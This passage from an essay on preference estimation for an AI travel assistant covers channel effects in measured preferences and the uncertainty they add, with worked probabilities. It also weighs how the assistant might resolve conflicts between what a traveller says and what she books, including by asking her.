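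The person term here may partly reflect a habit of giving high numbers. A taste for quiet is most like the personal views about particular states, and the study can't show how much those views depended on the method, because the method's effect on them is mixed into the error. Everyone also completed all three methods in one session, so a passing mood would count as part of the person.

Studies that repeat the same questions can estimate how much a person's answers shift overall from one occasion to the next. *Group Differences in Opinion Instability and Measurement Errors* (2023) analysed college students' opinions over several waves and estimated this person-by-occasion variance at zero. Individual students did not become generally more or less favourable between waves. Their answers to particular questions varied a lot, but the analysis could not separate real changes of mind from careless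 answers.

### What a channel effect does to confidence

A simple model shows how the person-by-channel term affects a single user's estimate. Let m be the stable part of her preference and c the effect of a particular channel on it:

preference shown in a channel = m + c

The channel effect c has mean zero and standard deviation t across channels. After the questioning, the assistant's posterior has standard deviation s. That posterior describes the preference she shows in dialogue, which includes the dialogue's own channel effect. The assistant wrongly treats the posterior as a description of m, or of what she will show in other channels.

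With a flat prior, which treats every value of m as equally likely beforehand, the variance is s² for the preference shown in dialogue. It rises to s² + t² for the stable part of her preference, because the dialogue may have pushed her score up or down, and to s² + 2t² for the preference she will show in a new channel, because that channel adds an effect of its own.

Suppose the estimate is 0.5, s is 0.1 and t is 0.4. If the assistant ignores channel effects, zero is five standard deviations away, and the assistant will be almost certain that she favours quiet in her bookings too. If it includes them, the variance is 0.01 + 0.32 = 0.33 and the standard deviation is about 0.57, so the chance that she favours quiet in her bookings is only 81%. The next table shows how further evidence would change this chance if every channel gave the same estimate of 0.5.

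| Evidence | Chance that the stable part favours quiet | Chance that a new channel favours quiet |
|---|---|---|
| One dialogue | 89% | 81% |
| One dialogue with unlimited questions | 89% | 81% |
| Two channels | 96% | 84% |
| Four channels | 99% | 87% |
| Unlimited channels | 100% | 89% |

Asking more questions in the same dialogue can reduce only s, which was already small, and reducing it to zero raises the chance from 80.8% to 81.2%. A second channel helps because its effect is a separate draw, so the average of the two is closer to the stable part. Even if we knew the stable part perfectly, we still wouldn't know the effect of the next channel, so the last column stops at 89%. A developer who cares only about bookings would do better to observe several bookings, because past and future bookings share the same channel effect.

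If the second channel disagrees, and her bookings give an estimate of −0.1 with the same s, the average is 0.2 and the chance that a third channel favours quiet falls to 66%. An assistant whose model leaves out channel effects would multiply the two channels' likelihoods. It would get the same average but a standard deviation of only 0.07, and would be 99.8% sure that she favours quiet. Its standard deviation would be the same if the two channels had agreed perfectly.

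*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) warns that when two confident estimates conflict, at least one rests on a bad assumption, so a system should fall back on a broader distribution over the person's possible preferences. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that two sources with different blind spots together leave less ambiguity than either alone, but notes that most sources seem to have similar blind spots.

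### Why t has to come from other users

One user with two channels gives only one difference, which is too little to estimate how large such differences usually are. In the example above, the difference is 0.6. The expected squared difference is 2s² + 2t², so the best guess for t is about 0.41, but a 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to more than 13. If her two scores had matched, the best guess would have been zero. With 200 users and a true t of 0.4, the interval would typically run from about 0.36 to 0.44.

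Pooling users in this way assumes, among other things, that channel effects are about equally large for everybody. They may be smaller for people who spend fifty nights a year in hotels than for people planning a first trip, and a single t would then make the assistant too cautious about the first group and too confident about the second. Estimating t separately for groups defined in advance would help, if each group is large enough.

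Another assumption is that the next channel resembles the ones in the data. *Measuring medical students' professional competencies in a problem-based curriculum* explains that generalizability studies usually treat conditions as exchangeable, and that conditions that aren't exchangeable need separate studies. A developer who estimates t from a dialogue and a rating form learns how much answers vary between two kinds of question, but bookings may differ from answers by more than that.

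The model also assumes that the channels' effects are unrelated to each other. If a wish to please raises a traveller's score in both the dialogue and the rating form, the difference between the two scores hides it. With a correlation of .5 between the two effects, a true t of 0.4 would be estimated as 0.28. Essink-Bot and colleagues found this kind of overlap. The strongest pattern in their data was that people who gave high or low values in one version of the time trade-off tended to do the same in the other, and this tendency was unrelated to their marks on the line.

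If all the dialogues took place in March and all the bookings in September, changes in preferences over the summer would look like channel effects. To separate the two, the developer needs data from both channels on both dates. A shift that affects everyone, such as a general tendency to overstate what one would pay, should go into the channel's average, not into t.

Shavelson and Webb call variance estimates the "Achilles heel" of the theory because they are unstable in samples of the usual size and can be negative. Researchers often replace a negative estimate with zero. If an assistant did this, it would set t to zero and restore the false certainty the model was meant to remove. Shavelson and Webb favour Bayesian estimates, which rule out negative values and give a range.

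A prior estimated from pooled data can also replace the flat prior, which does not pull unusual estimates toward the average. If the stable part averages zero across travellers with a standard deviation of 0.5, a score of 0.5 from one dialogue is probably too high, and the 81% falls to about 72%.

### Four responses to a conflict

**Widening the uncertainty** suits random error and is the right default for differences that nobody can yet explain. An assistant that books without asking only when it is more than 90% confident would ask the traveller first at 81%, which takes her a few seconds. Widening is a poor permanent response to a difference with a pattern, because the assistant would remain unsure about trips it could predict.

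If the misses depend on the type of trip, the assistant should **keep separate estimates by context**. A traveller might score 0.5 on holiday and −0.4 on work trips. The average of 0.05 describes neither, and widening the uncertainty around it wouldn't help the assistant decide which room to list first. If her work bookings only reflect her employer's price limit, the assistant should apply that limit to work trips and stop counting those bookings as evidence of her taste. Each split leaves fewer observations per estimate, and a developer who keeps splitting can explain away every miss. A new context is worth keeping only if it improves predictions of later trips.

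Some causes of disagreement are known only to the user, so the assistant may need to **show her the conflict**. It can't tell whether she praised quiet rooms to sound sensible or began to sleep badly last month. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe an assistant booking a flight for Alice, who said she wanted the shortest one but had usually chosen cheaper ones. Four flights are available, from nine hours for $1 to one hour for $9. The one-hour flight fits what she said and the nine-hour flight fits her past choices, but if she cares about both time and price, she could prefer either of the flights in the middle. The assistant should therefore keep all four open and ask her.

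How it asks will affect the answer. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten people looking at finished software interfaces requested 332 changes when prompted. Several said the polished appearance had kept them from thinking of changes on their own. A complete itinerary with a confirmation button could discourage corrections in the same way, whereas showing two real rooms with their prices would make the alternative visible. In a further study with 12 people, reactions to being asked varied more between users than between tasks, so some travellers may welcome such a question and others may find it a nuisance.

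Declining to act is the safest response when the assistant's probabilities are suspect because its model is wrong or its questions may have created the preference. Widening the posterior is less safe because it may still leave out the right description of the traveller.

A system that declines to choose between conflicting estimates can still take steps that are useful under both. Krasheninnikov and colleagues simulate a kitchen robot with one source of evidence that favours cake and another that favours avocado toast. The robot should make dough, which both require, and then stop. But if both sources might be wrong and the person might want pasta instead, the robot should leave the flour unused, because making dough would use up the flour that pasta needs.

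The travel assistant faces the same choice. If the estimate from either the dialogue or the bookings must be right, it can book the train, narrow the hotels to quiet rooms and cheap ones, and leave the final choice open. If the traveller may be someone who cares about neither quiet nor low prices and takes a high price as a sign of cleanliness, even that shortlist is too narrow. Rooms sell out, so a refundable reservation may be better than waiting. The kitchen was a small simulation, and the researchers did not test these policies on people.

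### Which channel should the assistant obey?

Better measurement may confirm that what a person says she wants really does differ from what she chooses. For example, a traveller may say, calmly and repeatedly, that she wants to pay for quiet, yet keep booking the cheap room above the bar. An assistant that predicts both what she says and what she books still has to decide which to follow.

The best argument for following **reflective statements** is that a person thinking about her life as a whole can weigh things that she ignores while booking. Late at night, with a price on the screen, she notices the saving more than the noise. But the statement has to be carefully considered. Popowski and colleagues compare their interviews with those of librarians, who treat a reader's first request as provisional and often misleading, and keep asking until the real need is clear. On this view, what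 she would say after such an interview should take priority. The weakness is that people can also make reflective statements for show. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that Alice may ask for avocado toast only to impress her friends. Popowski and colleagues also note that preferences often become clear only when people meet a real example, which is a reason to give experience some priority over reflection.

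Supporters of **repeated behaviour** build on that point. A traveller who has slept above the bar five times knows what she is buying. Her choices may reflect things she has never put into words, such as how little time she spends in the room or what else the money pays for. But habit or weak self-control may explain the repetition, as with any unprompted choice, and users can keep engaging with a platform while saying they want something else.

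A trial would not settle this dispute by itself. A developer could have one version of the assistant follow what people say they want and another follow what they book, then compare the results. But judging the results by survey ratings would favour reflective statements from the start, just as judging them by the number of bookings would favour behaviour.

Letting **the user rule** avoids having the developer make that choice for everyone. The assistant would show her the conflict and ask which side to follow. She knows things that neither channel records, such as whether she was short of money in May, and she will be the one sleeping in the room. There is some evidence that people find some methods better than others for expressing their preferences. In *Assessing patient preferences for medical decision making*, participants rated five ways of stating a treatment preference on a five-point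 scale. Agreement that they had been able to express which treatment they preferred ranged from 3.1 for the lowest-rated method to 4.0 for the highest. A high rating doesn't show that a method predicts what people later choose.

One objection is that a ruling is also an answer to a question, and how the question is asked can affect it. She may stand by what she said because the assistant is asking, then choose the cheaper room when she next sees the prices. A ruling therefore deserves no special trust as evidence of what she prefers. But it can be defended as an instruction about her own affairs. If she tells the assistant to hide rooms on busy roads, the assistant can be obliged to do so even if her instruction doesn't accurately predict what she would have booked.

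That reply is persuasive for an assistant that acts on her behalf, provided she has seen both sides of the conflict and can easily change the instruction. But it gives the assistant no reason to change its forecast. If she reverses the instruction before every trip, the assistant should obey each time and also ask her, at a calm time between trips, whether she still wants the rule.
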